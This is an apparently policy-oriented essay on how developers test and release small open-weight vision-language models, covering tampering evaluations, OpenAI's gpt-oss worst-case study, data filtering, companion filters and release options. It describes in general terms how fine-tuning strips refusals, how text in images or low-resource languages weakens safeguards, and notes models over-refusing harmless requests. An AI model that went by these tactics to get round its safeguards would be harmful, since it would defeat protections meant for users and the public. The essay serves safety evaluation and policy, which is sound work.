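A small vision-language model could fail the first two conditions even if it were no more capable than its rivals. If a well-known company put it in a simple phone app, it would reach people who had never heard of the alternatives or could not install them. The model could fail the third condition if it was good at finding documents in a large collection and the rival was better at reading them. An assessor therefore has to compare how easy the models are to find and use, as well as their scores.

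Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell raise the third objection, about the burden of proof, in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They quote the investor Martin Casado, who argued that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand the marginal risks of AI. In their view, such a high standard leads governments to neglect harms that are hard to measure or have not happened yet. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, completed nine missions before it exploded on its tenth launch. Casper and his colleagues want regulators to begin with rules that help produce evidence, instead of waiting for it.

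This objection is especially strong for small open models, because the fourth step requires the kind of evidence that misuse on a private computer rarely leaves behind. If missing evidence always counted in favour of release, developers could publish almost any small model.

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* makes the opposite complaint, warning that proposals in the US Congress to allow open releases only of low-risk frontier models would make it a crime to upload, or even download, others. It argues that banks, social media platforms, cybersecurity firms and suppliers of dangerous materials can also provide defenses outside the model. This argument works well for identity fraud, because a bank can stop a thief from using a stolen document, but poorly for stalking, where there may be no company to stop someone who works out where a photograph was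 taken from finding the person in it.

The six steps do not determine who should bear the burden of proof. Kapoor and colleagues found that the evidence was too weak to establish the marginal risk of several misuses, which does not mean the risk was low. What to do while the risk is unknown should depend on how severe the harm could be, whether anyone could reverse it, and what users would lose by waiting.

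To address small, repeated increases in risk, Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend has changed the threshold for release. For document reading, a developer could test every new model on the same 1,000 specimen identity cards and report how it compares with both the best existing open model and the text-recognition software of 2023. Before seeing the results, the developer would also need to set a limit on the total increase since 2023. Other developers' releases count towards that total, so a regulator or an independent laboratory would have to run the same test on their models too.

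## Testing the model as its users could alter it

A test on specimen identity cards measures how well one version of a model reads them. Anyone who downloads that version can change it, so the developer also needs to know what the changed versions could do. Tests meant to measure this are called tampering evaluations.

Altering a model can substantially change its test score. One of OpenAI's tests consists of detailed questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released version of OpenAI's text-only gpt-oss-120b scored zero because it refused to answer. OpenAI then trained a private copy to stop refusing and to improve at biology, and that copy scored above the human expert baseline of about 20% (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

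### Why the published copy is a poor guide

A low score on a dangerous task can mean that the model won't do it or that it can't:

*measured success = share of requests attempted × success rate on those attempts*

Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and succeeds at 60% of the rest, so its measured success rate is 6%. Someone who removes the refusals raises that rate to 60% without teaching the model anything, and further training might raise it further. Developers should therefore report refusals and failures separately.

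Trying more prompts doesn't solve the problem. Che and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that bad behaviour found by prompting gives only a lower bound on the worst a model could do. If a thousand prompts produce no harmful answer, a different prompt still could, and the result is even weaker evidence of how the model would behave after somebody retrained it.

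Most users don't need to retrain the model themselves, because they can download a copy that someone else has altered. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that model hubs host millions of models, many of them altered copies of a fairly small number of original releases. Nothing requires an altered copy to pass the original's safety tests before people use it. Özcan and colleagues report that after gpt-oss was released, hundreds of versions without safeguards appeared.

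### An order for the tests

Developers can start with the copy they publish and work towards the most heavily altered one.

| Copy to test | Who would use it | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| As shipped, with any filters | Customers of an app built on the model | Harmful answers, and refusals of harmless requests |
| Quantised | Most people with a phone or laptop | Changes in accuracy and in refusals |
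| With companion filters off | Anyone who downloads only the weights | What the model's own training still prevents |
| After harmless fine-tuning | Businesses and hobbyists | Refusals lost by accident |
| After worst-case fine-tuning | A determined attacker, and anyone who obtains that copy | The best performance on each misuse of concern |

The second test takes little extra work because many developers already publish a 4-bit file. Casper and colleagues list quantisation among the changes that can weaken a model's safeguards, so the developer should repeat both the refusal tests and the accuracy tests on that file.

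The result with the filters on is still useful after testing with them off, because filters help against accidents and unsophisticated misusers, according to the UK AI Security Institute. The difference between the two results shows how much the filters contribute for people who leave them on.

Fine-tuning on harmless data deserves its own test because it can unintentionally damage safeguards. An office that trains a model on its invoices might make it refuse fewer dangerous requests, and would have no reason to check. The model's developer could fine-tune copies on receipts, medical forms and text in a new language, then see whether each still refuses what the original refused.

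Worst-case fine-tuning is the most informative test and the hardest to do well. Testers have to try to improve the model's abilities as well as remove its refusals. GeoVista-7B, for example, became good at working out where photographs were taken through training that had little to do with refusals. The result also depends on the training examples, the length of training and many other settings. Casper and colleagues warn that a safeguard that withstands one kind of alteration may fail against another, and that trying every combination is impractical.

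*TamperBench* (2026) attempts to standardise this work. For each combination of model and attack, it tries a range of settings, then measures how harmful and how useful the altered copy is. Usefulness matters because a copy that complies with every request but writes nonsense adds little risk. The researchers tested 21 open-weight language models and, according to the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, could tamper with all of them.

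Only the developer's own staff or trusted outsiders should run this last test, because the altered copy is what the developer wants to keep out of circulation. OpenAI did not release its altered weights and described how it trained them only in general terms. For a small vision-language model, much of the testing can use harmless material, such as specimen passports and photographs that volunteers took in known places.

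Every result is a lower bound on what users could make the model do, so a bad result at any stage can be enough to stop a release. Passing a stage only justifies going on to the next one.

### What images add

Some requests are dangerous only when the text and image are combined. Suppose someone photographs a bottle of bleach beside an ammonia-based cleaner and asks how to combine them for a better result. The photograph and question are each ordinary, but the user could accidentally make toxic gas by mixing the cleaners. A good answer warns the user not to mix them and suggests using one alone, which is safer than a bare refusal that leaves the user to experiment.

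In *Can Vision-Language Models Stay Helpful When Facing Implicit Risks?*, Deng, Xing and colleagues (2026) cite unsafe response rates of 30% to more than 64% for existing models on such pairs. They also tested Qwen3-VL-4B, which takes up about 2 GB at 4 bits and could run on many phones. They scored its answers to 300 inputs for safety and helpfulness under three conditions.

| What the model received | Refused in the first sentence | Safe and helpful |
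|---|---|---|
| Picture and request only | 12.9% | 25.0% |
| With existing notes on the user's intent | 45.0% | 11.7% |
| With notes limited to what the picture and text supported | 12.1% | 41.7% |

The existing notes were often written on the assumption of a bad motive, and with them the model refused more than three times as often. Its average safety score rose only slightly, and the share of answers with the top safety mark fell from 25.0% to 11.7%. The more careful notes left the refusal rate almost unchanged but raised the share of good answers by 16.7 percentage points. A developer who reported only refusals would have ranked the existing notes as the safest condition and missed the improvement from the more careful ones.

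The exact figures are uncertain. The refusal percentages don't correspond to whole numbers out of 300, but they do out of 240, and all the other scores fit a sample of 60. If the researchers split the inputs into groups of 240 and 60, 25.0% means 15 good answers.

Text inside images needs a separate check, because a model that can read a road sign can also read a harmful request on a sheet of paper, and it may refuse that request less reliably than a typed one. Deng and colleagues say current models do well on some tests of this kind, including the FigStep benchmark. Still, a developer can easily present the same request as typed text, as print in a picture and as a photograph of handwriting, then compare the answers. It should repeat the comparison on the quantised copy, which may read the text differently.

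Users can also switch languages without altering the model. In *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models*, Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B on harmful requests in ten languages. The model gave unsafe answers to 30.7% of requests where the danger came mainly from the image and 19.6% of those where it came mainly from the text. Another AI model graded the answers, and any it did not label safe counted as unsafe.

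Those figures are averages over the ten languages. Safeguards tend to be weaker in languages with less training data, and the ten did not include Hindi, Swahili or Indonesian. A developer that expects people to use its model in those languages should test it in those languages too and report the results for each language separately.

Refusal tests of any kind are little help in assessing misuse when the request looks ordinary. For reading documents, working out where photographs were taken and searching footage, the developer has to measure how accurate an altered copy of the model could become.

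### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues carried out the best-known test of this kind. They imagined an attacker who had good technical skills, access to suitable training data and at least $1 million to spend on computing, but who couldn't build such a model from scratch.

Researchers first produced a copy of the model that refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. They then trained versions of the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking. They trained the biology version to search the web and to answer specialist questions, including some on laboratory protocols with deliberate errors. They trained the hacking version on 264 puzzles from security competitions.

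Wallace and colleagues compared these versions with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of four internal tests and did worse on the other three. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols. It generally outperformed the open models, though often by a small margin. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model with web access.

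Training barely improved the hacking results. The original model never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. None of the models could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too soon.

OpenAI concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models but would not substantially advance them. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open models, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could already do with them and overestimated what gpt-oss would add. But their training data was limited and their tools were simple, so a better-equipped attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss.

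#### The outside review

OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to review the method. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. One urgent recommendation was to report refusals separately from lack of ability. Another led to a check of ProtocolQA, the test on laboratory protocols. An earlier version had overestimated the models' performance, so OpenAI corrected it and retested every model.

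METR considered five of the urgent recommendations implemented and the sixth, which asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High, only partly implemented. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share them. Outsiders can therefore see how gpt-oss compared with o3 but not how close either model came to those thresholds.

The review was deliberately narrow. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, OpenAI approved METR's text before publication, and recommendations had to be feasible within 14 business days. METR did not judge whether OpenAI should release the model, or consider what would happen if a biology start-up retrained gpt-oss extensively for its own work and published the result for others to build on. With open weights, an attacker can start from a copy that honest developers have already paid to improve.

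#### What has changed since

Developers can no longer cite the study's gpt-oss results as evidence that open models are poor hackers. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that for six Firefox releases, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes into working exploits before users received the updates. GLM-5.3 is, however, too large to run on a home computer.

The biology results are also becoming outdated, so a developer releasing a small open model in late 2026 needs new tests. By July 2025, OpenAI had begun treating its ChatGPT Agent as High capability in biology. By the summer of 2026, a gaming graphics card could probably run a model of similar general ability, though perhaps not one as skilled in biology. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might eventually reach the High level.

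### How few developers do this

In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed how developers had evaluated open-weight models released from 2025 to April 2026. They argue that most existing practices were designed for closed models and overlook the risks specific to open weights, and they propose four standards of "proportional evaluation". Only one of the 37 model families they reviewed met all four, and most met none.

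This finding means that people who download these models, and officials who have to judge them, usually lack the evidence they need. It also weakens comparisons between releases, because a new model may look no riskier than an older one that nobody tested properly. The 36 families that failed the standard were not necessarily dangerous, because a harmless model can fail if nobody has run the right tests.

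Even large companies don't always test their models as users could alter them. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers a 32B open-weight model for programming, about the size of the largest models that fit on a gaming graphics card. Meta compared it with three larger open models and found it no more dangerous in hacking, chemistry or biology. Meta tried several sets of instructions to get the best performance from the model, but did not fine-tune it for harm.

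| | gpt-oss-120b | Code World Model |
|---|---|---|
| Copy trained not to refuse | Tested | Not tested |
| Copy trained for dangerous tasks | Tested for biology and hacking | Left for future evaluations |
| Attacker assumed | Skilled, with at least $1 million for computing | Not an expert in developing language models |
| Comparison models | Three open models and o3 | Three open models, including gpt-oss-120b |
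| Image tasks | None; the model handles only text | Excluded |

Meta left out malicious fine-tuning because it assumed the misuser would not be an expert. That assumption suits a hosted model better than a published one, because amateurs can download a copy that an expert has altered. Meta also noticed that models sometimes described how to solve a hacking challenge without carrying out the steps, possibly because of their safety training. It acknowledged that malicious fine-tuning would have given a more complete picture of the models' abilities.

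Neither report offers a template for image tests. A developer of a small vision-language model could adopt OpenAI's method of testing altered copies but would have to add its own tests of how well the model reads documents, how well it works out where photographs were taken, and how it responds to risky combinations of text and pictures.

### Whether small developers can afford it

A university group that publishes a 1B model cannot spend $1 million attacking it, and a rule requiring it to would leave open releases to the largest companies. But smaller models cost less to fine-tune. Casper and colleagues note that a model may resist thousands of steps of retraining, but those steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. A developer that could afford to train a small model can usually afford to fine-tune several copies of it.

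Expertise and test material are harder to obtain. Few small teams know how to assess whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, and such teams shouldn't collect the material needed to find out. They can reasonably begin with preliminary, low-cost evaluations, as METR's template policy for developers of non-frontier models does. The template has separate, more demanding measures for frontier models. Özcan and colleagues similarly propose stricter conditions for more capable models.

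*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan et al., 2026) offers a way to decide which tests are worth requiring. According to Irregular's *Science Policy Forum Paper*, its three-step framework weighs an evaluation against the burden on the developer in computing, staff time and disruption. The evaluation must also suit its purpose. An elaborate virology test would reveal little about a 1B model that cannot answer basic biology questions. Testing the same model on 1,000 specimen identity cards might take an afternoon and would measure something it can probably do.

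The evidence on size supports lighter testing of small models for some risks. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, publishes free software for comparing models with and without their safeguards. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* reports that the difference often widens as models get larger, as it did in tests of the Llama 3 family. This finding concerns harmful requests that a model would normally refuse, so it doesn't justify lighter testing of a model's ability to work out where a photograph was taken or to read documents.

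Small developers can also share testers. *aiXamine* (2026) ran 46 tests of safety, security and privacy on 121 models, from 0.8B parameters upwards, including Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models. It publishes a report on each model. No model came first in everything, which is a reason to distrust any single safety score. But it tested the models only through their inputs and outputs, so its reports can't replace the tests on fine-tuned copies.

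Governments have the staff for more demanding work, but they sometimes lack the mandate or act too late. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, evaluated Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking after its release in November 2025 and found only a modest improvement on an earlier DeepSeek model. The evaluation was useful for judging later releases but came too late to affect this one. The Trump administration has since set up a voluntary review of AI models, but it apparently excludes those with open weights, according to MacCarthy's *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026).

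Shared testing would also help with altered copies that appear after a release. The original developer can test likely alterations but cannot anticipate everything that others will train the model to do. Whoever publishes a copy with a substantial new ability is best placed to test that ability first. For instance, someone who fine-tunes a model to identify where photographs were taken already has test images and accuracy figures, and could report how often the model correctly places ordinary private snapshots as well as street panoramas.

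## Choosing safeguards and the form of release

After testing altered copies of its model, a developer has to decide which safeguards to build and how widely to share the weights. A safeguard should be judged mainly by whether it still works after someone downloads the model. If the model never learned a dangerous subject, a user has to teach it that subject, but if the model learned it and was then trained to refuse, the user only has to undo the refusals. A separate filter works only while the user leaves it on.

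Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute rated the available techniques in August 2025 and considered two especially important: choosing the training data carefully, which reduces the risk, and auditing the model with full access to its weights, which measures it.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can be kept from learning biology that might help someone make a weapon. The team came from EleutherAI (a non-profit research group), the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, and first released the study in 2025. They measured the unwanted knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on related but fairly harmless biology.

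Their filter had two steps:

1. A language model listed key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Software then searched all the training data for those terms and kept every document with fewer than two of them, about 92% of the total.
2. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, read the rest and removed those it judged to be about the subject.

The classifier used about 0.83% as much computation as training the model, and filtering took a day and a half on 80 data-centre processors. The share would be higher for a smaller model, because the classifier processes the same text whatever the model's size. For a language model with 2.6B parameters, like the one in LFM2.5-VL-3B, it would be about 2.2%. A developer can filter the text once and reuse it for later models.

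O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9B parameters on 550 billion tokens each. For the strictest version, they dropped every document the keyword search had flagged, without using the classifier. In the last stage of training, this removed 9.36% of documents, compared with 4.96% when they used the classifier, so nearly half of the flagged documents were probably harmless. Even so, the strict version did no worse on tests of general knowledge.

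The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models protected by the best methods applied after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles didn't teach them the biology either, though it quickly disabled the other safeguards. An office that fine-tunes a filtered model on its invoices is therefore unlikely to make it dangerous by accident.

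#### How much protection this gives

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many. Anyone equipped to run 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good training material to be the bigger obstacle, though only one person has to overcome it and share the result. WMDP's developers reported spending over $200,000 on its documents and questions.

The filtered model's resistance to learning the removed material may also be less dependable than it first appeared. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) reports that in short training runs on the same 6.9B models, the filtered version's advantage could largely disappear after a change that took little compute and left its answers the same. A user would still need the removed material to teach it to the model, but developers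 shouldn't promise that undoing a filter will take any particular amount of work.

Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering training data works best for whole fields of science or engineering, and less well for narrow topics or for tendencies such as rudeness or compliance with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a model can be rude without precise knowledge, whereas technical facts come from a small share of the training documents. The details of the filter also matter, since an attempt to filter the data for gpt-oss was ineffective.

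A filter also doesn't stop a model from using information that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that were hard for non-experts but trivial with the right passage. The filtered models answered well when given the passage.

### What carries over to images and to distilled models

*Deep Ignorance* covers only text models, and Casper and colleagues list filtering for other kinds of data as an open problem. The nearest evidence comes from *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), which studies models trained on protein sequences. Removing viral proteins from the training data made models of 35M to 3B parameters worse at modelling viral proteins but not other proteins. The effect was stronger in the larger models.

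A vision-language model probably holds most of its technical knowledge in its language model, so filtering the training text should still help. This works only if the developer trains its own language model. A developer that adds vision to somebody else's finished model inherits whatever knowledge that model already contains.

The training images need filtering as well. A model can learn the same facts from a scanned textbook page as from the deleted text, and a keyword search won't find words inside a picture. The developer would have to extract the text from each image and run it through the filter along with the caption. To catch unlabelled diagrams, the developer would need a classifier that can interpret images.

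Image input also makes it easier to give a model information it lacks. A user can photograph a page of a manual and ask what it means, and a model built to read documents can usually answer.

Filtering training data is the wrong way to prevent most of the misuses that image-reading models make easier. A developer can't remove the ability to read identity cards without damaging the ability to read receipts and forms. It could leave out exercises that teach the model to name exact locations, but a model that describes streets to blind people still has to learn from street scenes. Omitting these exercises may achieve little, since users could add the skill with a few thousand examples, as Wang and colleagues did.

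Many small models learn partly from the outputs of larger ones, a method called distillation. O'Brien and colleagues cite experiments by Lee and colleagues, who distilled models of up to 500M parameters and reached similar conclusions about durable ignorance. Distillation could make filtering easier, because the developer chooses the questions and can inspect the larger model's answers before training on them. For example, a model that learns only from descriptions of streets should learn very little virology. But if the small model starts from weights that already contain that knowledge, careful distillation won't remove it.

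### Training meant to resist alteration

Other methods are meant to suppress dangerous knowledge after the model has learned it. Circuit breaking, for example, trains the model so that its internal calculations become scrambled when they relate to the unwanted subject. The UK AI Security Institute judged in 2025 that users could undo current methods with "just dozens of training examples in a matter of minutes".

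Other estimates count training steps, each of which can include many examples. In his talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper put the limit at a few dozen steps, or perhaps a couple of hundred. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts it at several hundred. The figures vary with the method and the attack, but by any of these estimates, the methods would not delay a determined user for long. Tse and colleagues report that these methods tend to hide knowledge instead of removing it, which helps explain why it returns so quickly.

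Circuit breaking can still add protection to filtering. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, it stopped filtered models from using a passage that contained the answer, but no combination of defences worked once the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

The most promising recent result comes from suppressing knowledge during the main training run. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed the documents with the most medical content, up to 20% of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They measured how much medical text each model had to be trained on to match an unfiltered model at predicting medical papers.

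| Model size | Tokens needed after filtering alone | Tokens needed after filtering and suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113M | 0.13 million | 0.39 million | 3 |
| 224M | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4 |
| 521M | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 14 |
| 1,030M | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20 |

The growing ratio is encouraging, but 2 million tokens is only about as much text as 20 novels. These figures can't be compared with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because predicting medical papers is a different test from answering questions. On medical questions, the largest suppressed model still scored lower than the filtered one when the attack ended. Suppression also made that model somewhat worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine among those Glarou and Jaggi wanted to preserve.

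Their results support the institute's pessimism about methods applied after training. At the largest size, the post-training method they tested raised the amount of fine-tuning needed by only about 50% compared with filtering alone. Suppression during training may work much better, but nobody has shown that it works on a vision-language model or on a subject as closely tied to useful skills as reading documents.

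Some researchers hope to put dangerous knowledge into a separate part of the model and leave that part out of the release. Tse and colleagues say this has worked only at small scale so far. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes related research into whether developers can separate dangerous capabilities from general intelligence.

### Companion filters

Companion filters, which are separate programs that check requests to the model and its answers, are worth publishing because they help honest users and the businesses that build on the model. They don't stop malicious users, who can run the model without them.

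A filter for a vision-language model has to check the image and the question together. If a user sends a photo of two bottles of cleaning products and asks how to combine them, a filter that checks only the text or only the image would not flag the request.

False alarms would also be a problem here. If 100 of an app's million requests are dangerous, a filter that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 90 dangerous requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. If every flag blocked the answer, many users would switch the filter off. A warning would annoy them less and often be enough, since someone about to mix bleach and ammonia by mistake would want to know that it's dangerous.

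The filter also has to fit on the device. A 500M-parameter filter would add roughly 0.25 GB at 4 bits per parameter, which is manageable beside a 3 GB model but would double the memory that one of the smallest models needs.

### Four forms of release

No safeguard inside the weights reliably stops a determined user, so much depends on who gets them and when.

| Form of release | Whom it excludes | What the developer can learn before going further | How it fails |
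|---|---|---|---|
| API only | People without an account, and those the provider bans | How people use the model, from logs and complaints | The provider misses misuse, or a banned user returns |
| Staged release | Everyone outside the current group of testers | Faults and unexpected uses that testers report | The testers are too few or unlike later users |
| Download after an identity check | People who fail the check or won't take it | Who holds official copies, and what they choose to report | One approved user reposts the file |
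| Public download | Nobody with a suitable device | Very little, because there is no further step to hold back | A serious fault turns up after people have copied the weights |

#### API only

An API gives the provider the most control, but some of the attacks on open weights also work on hosted models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on ten examples through OpenAI's service, costing less than 20 cents, compromised a hosted model's safeguards. It argues that restricting downloads therefore does not fix the underlying weakness. That is a fair criticism of providers that sell fine-tuning, though they can still inspect the examples or stop offering the service.

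Casper describes a compromise called split deployment, in which the developer publishes some layers of the model and keeps the rest on its own servers. A small vision-language model released this way would lose much of the benefit of being downloadable, because it would no longer work offline.

#### Staged release

Developers have delayed releases over fears of misuse since at least 2019, when OpenAI withheld the full version of its text model GPT-2, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). A recent example is Z.AI's GLM-5.3, a Chinese model with 320B parameters and strong hacking skills. In August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.AI would delay releasing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Selected security partners got access first.

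eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. (Concordia AI later wrote its risk framework jointly with Z.AI.) Z.AI also published a record of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. After the two weeks, anyone could download the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register for their models with the strongest hacking skills.

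Delaying a release helps most when somebody can use the time to reduce the harm. Programmers can sometimes repair software in two weeks, but nobody can alter all the photographs that strangers have already copied. For a small image-reading model, the main benefit of releasing it in stages is the chance to find faults in the model itself.

A small trial can miss faults that would affect many people after release. If 500 testers use a model and none has a serious problem, the true rate could still be about 1 in 170 users, or 6,000 people in a million. This estimate assumes that the testers resemble later users and would notice a problem. The developer should therefore recruit people who will use the model in different languages and on different devices, and decide in advance which findings would stop the release.

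#### Download after an identity check

Özcan and colleagues suggest giving credentialed researchers access to some advanced models the way medical databases such as UK Biobank share data. Approved users would have to meet security standards. For researchers who don't need the weights, the developer could provide a sandbox, a controlled environment where they can use the model but not copy it.

Identity checks become less reliable at preventing leaks as the number of users grows. If each approved user has a 0.1% chance of leaking the file, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with 100 users, 63% with 1,000, and nearly 100% with 10,000. A small model is also easy to repost, because the file may be only a couple of gigabytes.

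Such checks could therefore work for a few dozen laboratories studying a dangerous model. They would do little for a model meant for a million phones, and would turn away some honest users who have no suitable documents or don't want to identify themselves.

#### Public download

Public release helps offline users and independent researchers the most, but it leaves the developer with the least control. The developer can still publish a filter, test results and clear instructions alongside the weights. A licence can forbid misuse, but it deters only people who expect someone to enforce it.

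### Tying openness to demonstrated safety

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues propose that developers open a model only as far as they can show it is safe. Most systems could remain openly available. Models that exceed a safety threshold but have clear scientific value would go only to verified researchers, or stay in a sandbox. Some future models might be too dangerous for any open release.

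The proposal leaves setting the thresholds mainly to government AI safety institutes, with help from specialists in fields such as biology. Özcan and colleagues point to the safety case as a way to organise the evidence. In a safety case, the developer makes a precise claim, such as "fine-tuned copies of this model give novices no meaningful help with biological weapons", and gives the evidence and reasoning for it.

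The proposed tiers would improve on the present situation, in which one company withholds a model as too risky while another publishes a similar one with little testing. They would also put the burden of proof on the developer, who is best placed to run the tests before release. But they would achieve little if only careful companies adopted them, because users could download a rival's model. The proposal also depends on tests that can reveal danger but can't prove a model is safe, so a small developer might never satisfy a strict regulator, even if its model were harmless.

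Özcan and colleagues are concerned with "advanced" general-purpose models, so a 3B vision-language model would almost certainly fall into the open tier. But sorting models by general capability would miss misuses that depend more on volume than on skill, such as reading stolen documents.

Tse and colleagues propose zones that deal with this better, although they wrote them for models near the frontier. A model belongs in the green zone, and can have a full open release, only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for altered copies as well as the original. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts or stages the release, and in the red zone, it suspends it. By this standard, even a model as small as 3B would move from green to yellow if fine-tuning made it much better at locating photographs than the tools people already have.

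### A worked choice for a 3B model

Suppose a company is developing a 3B vision-language model to read documents, menus and signs on a phone. It is training the language model itself and has tested a trial version. The best altered copy of that version reads 820 of 1,000 specimen identity cards, compared with 800 for an open model already available to download. After fine-tuning, the trial version places 50% of GeoVista's test pictures within 3 km of their true location, slightly below GeoVista-7B's 53%. It does little better than guessing on questions about dangerous biology, and fine-tuning barely helps.

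These invented results would put the model in the green zone, and the company could reasonably make the following choices for the final version.

| Option | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Remove sexual abuse images from the training data | Take | No legitimate use of the model requires them |
| Filter out text on dangerous biology | Take | It costs about 2% of the training computation, and later versions may be more capable |
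| Filter scanned pages and captions the same way | Take | Otherwise the images could teach what the text filter removed |
| Leave out exercises in naming exact locations | Take | The model doesn't need them to read signs, though users could add the skill later |
| Leave out identity cards and forms | Drop | The model would get worse at its main job, and a rival can already read them |
| Suppress knowledge during training | Drop for now | Researchers have tested it only on text models of about 1B parameters or less |
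| Train the model to refuse dangerous requests and warn about hazards | Take | It helps ordinary users, even though others can remove it |
| Add a method meant to resist alteration after training | Drop | A few dozen examples may undo it, and it could give the company false confidence |
| Include a companion filter, on by default | Take | It can warn about accidents and gives app makers a starting point |
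| Offer the model only through an API | Drop | Offline users would lose the benefit, while a thief could use the rival model |
| Require an identity check for downloads | Drop | One repost would defeat it, and honest users would bear the cost |
| Stage the release over four weeks | Take | Faults are still fixable before the weights are public |

The company would repeat its tests on the final version, since the new training data could change the results. During the four weeks, it would offer the model through its own API to a few hundred people, including blind users and small businesses. It would also give the weights to two or three outside laboratories under contract, so they could try alterations the company had not thought of. If neither group found a serious problem, the company would publish the weights, the filter and the test results together.

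The choice would be different if a laboratory fine-tuned the model to place 70% of the pictures within 3 km. That would beat every model in GeoVista's comparison, including the hosted ones, and releasing the weights would give this ability to anyone with a phone. The company should hold back the weights and keep the model on its API, with fine-tuning disabled, while it looks for the cause. If retraining didn't solve the problem, the company could publish a weaker model that still reads menus and receipts, provided altered copies of that model passed the same tests.

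## Checking which laws apply and which miss small models

Lawmakers in Europe and the United States single out the models that need the most oversight mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include a formula that gives a rough estimate:

*training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens*

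Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token: a multiplication and an addition to make the prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. LFM2.5-VL-3B has 3.1B parameters, and Liquid AI trained it on about 34 trillion tokens, so training took roughly 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP. Counting only the language model's 2.6B parameters gives 5.3 × 10²³. The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure, and the legal result is the same with either number.

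| Rule | Applies above | LFM2.5-VL-3B | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose model | 10²³ FLOP | 6 times above | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP | 16 times below | Safety testing, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| California's SB 53, frontier model | 10²⁶ FLOP | 160 times below | Public safety information, incident reports |

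California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers models starting at 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute. Developers of these models with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, uses the same compute threshold.

So LFM2.5-VL-3B comes under the EU's lightest rules for general-purpose models and under neither state's rules. To reach the EU's upper threshold, Liquid AI would have had to train it on more than 500 trillion tokens. The largest home models are much closer. A model the size of Muse Glimmer would reach the threshold with about 56 trillion tokens, and the Commission's examples include small models trained on 36 trillion.

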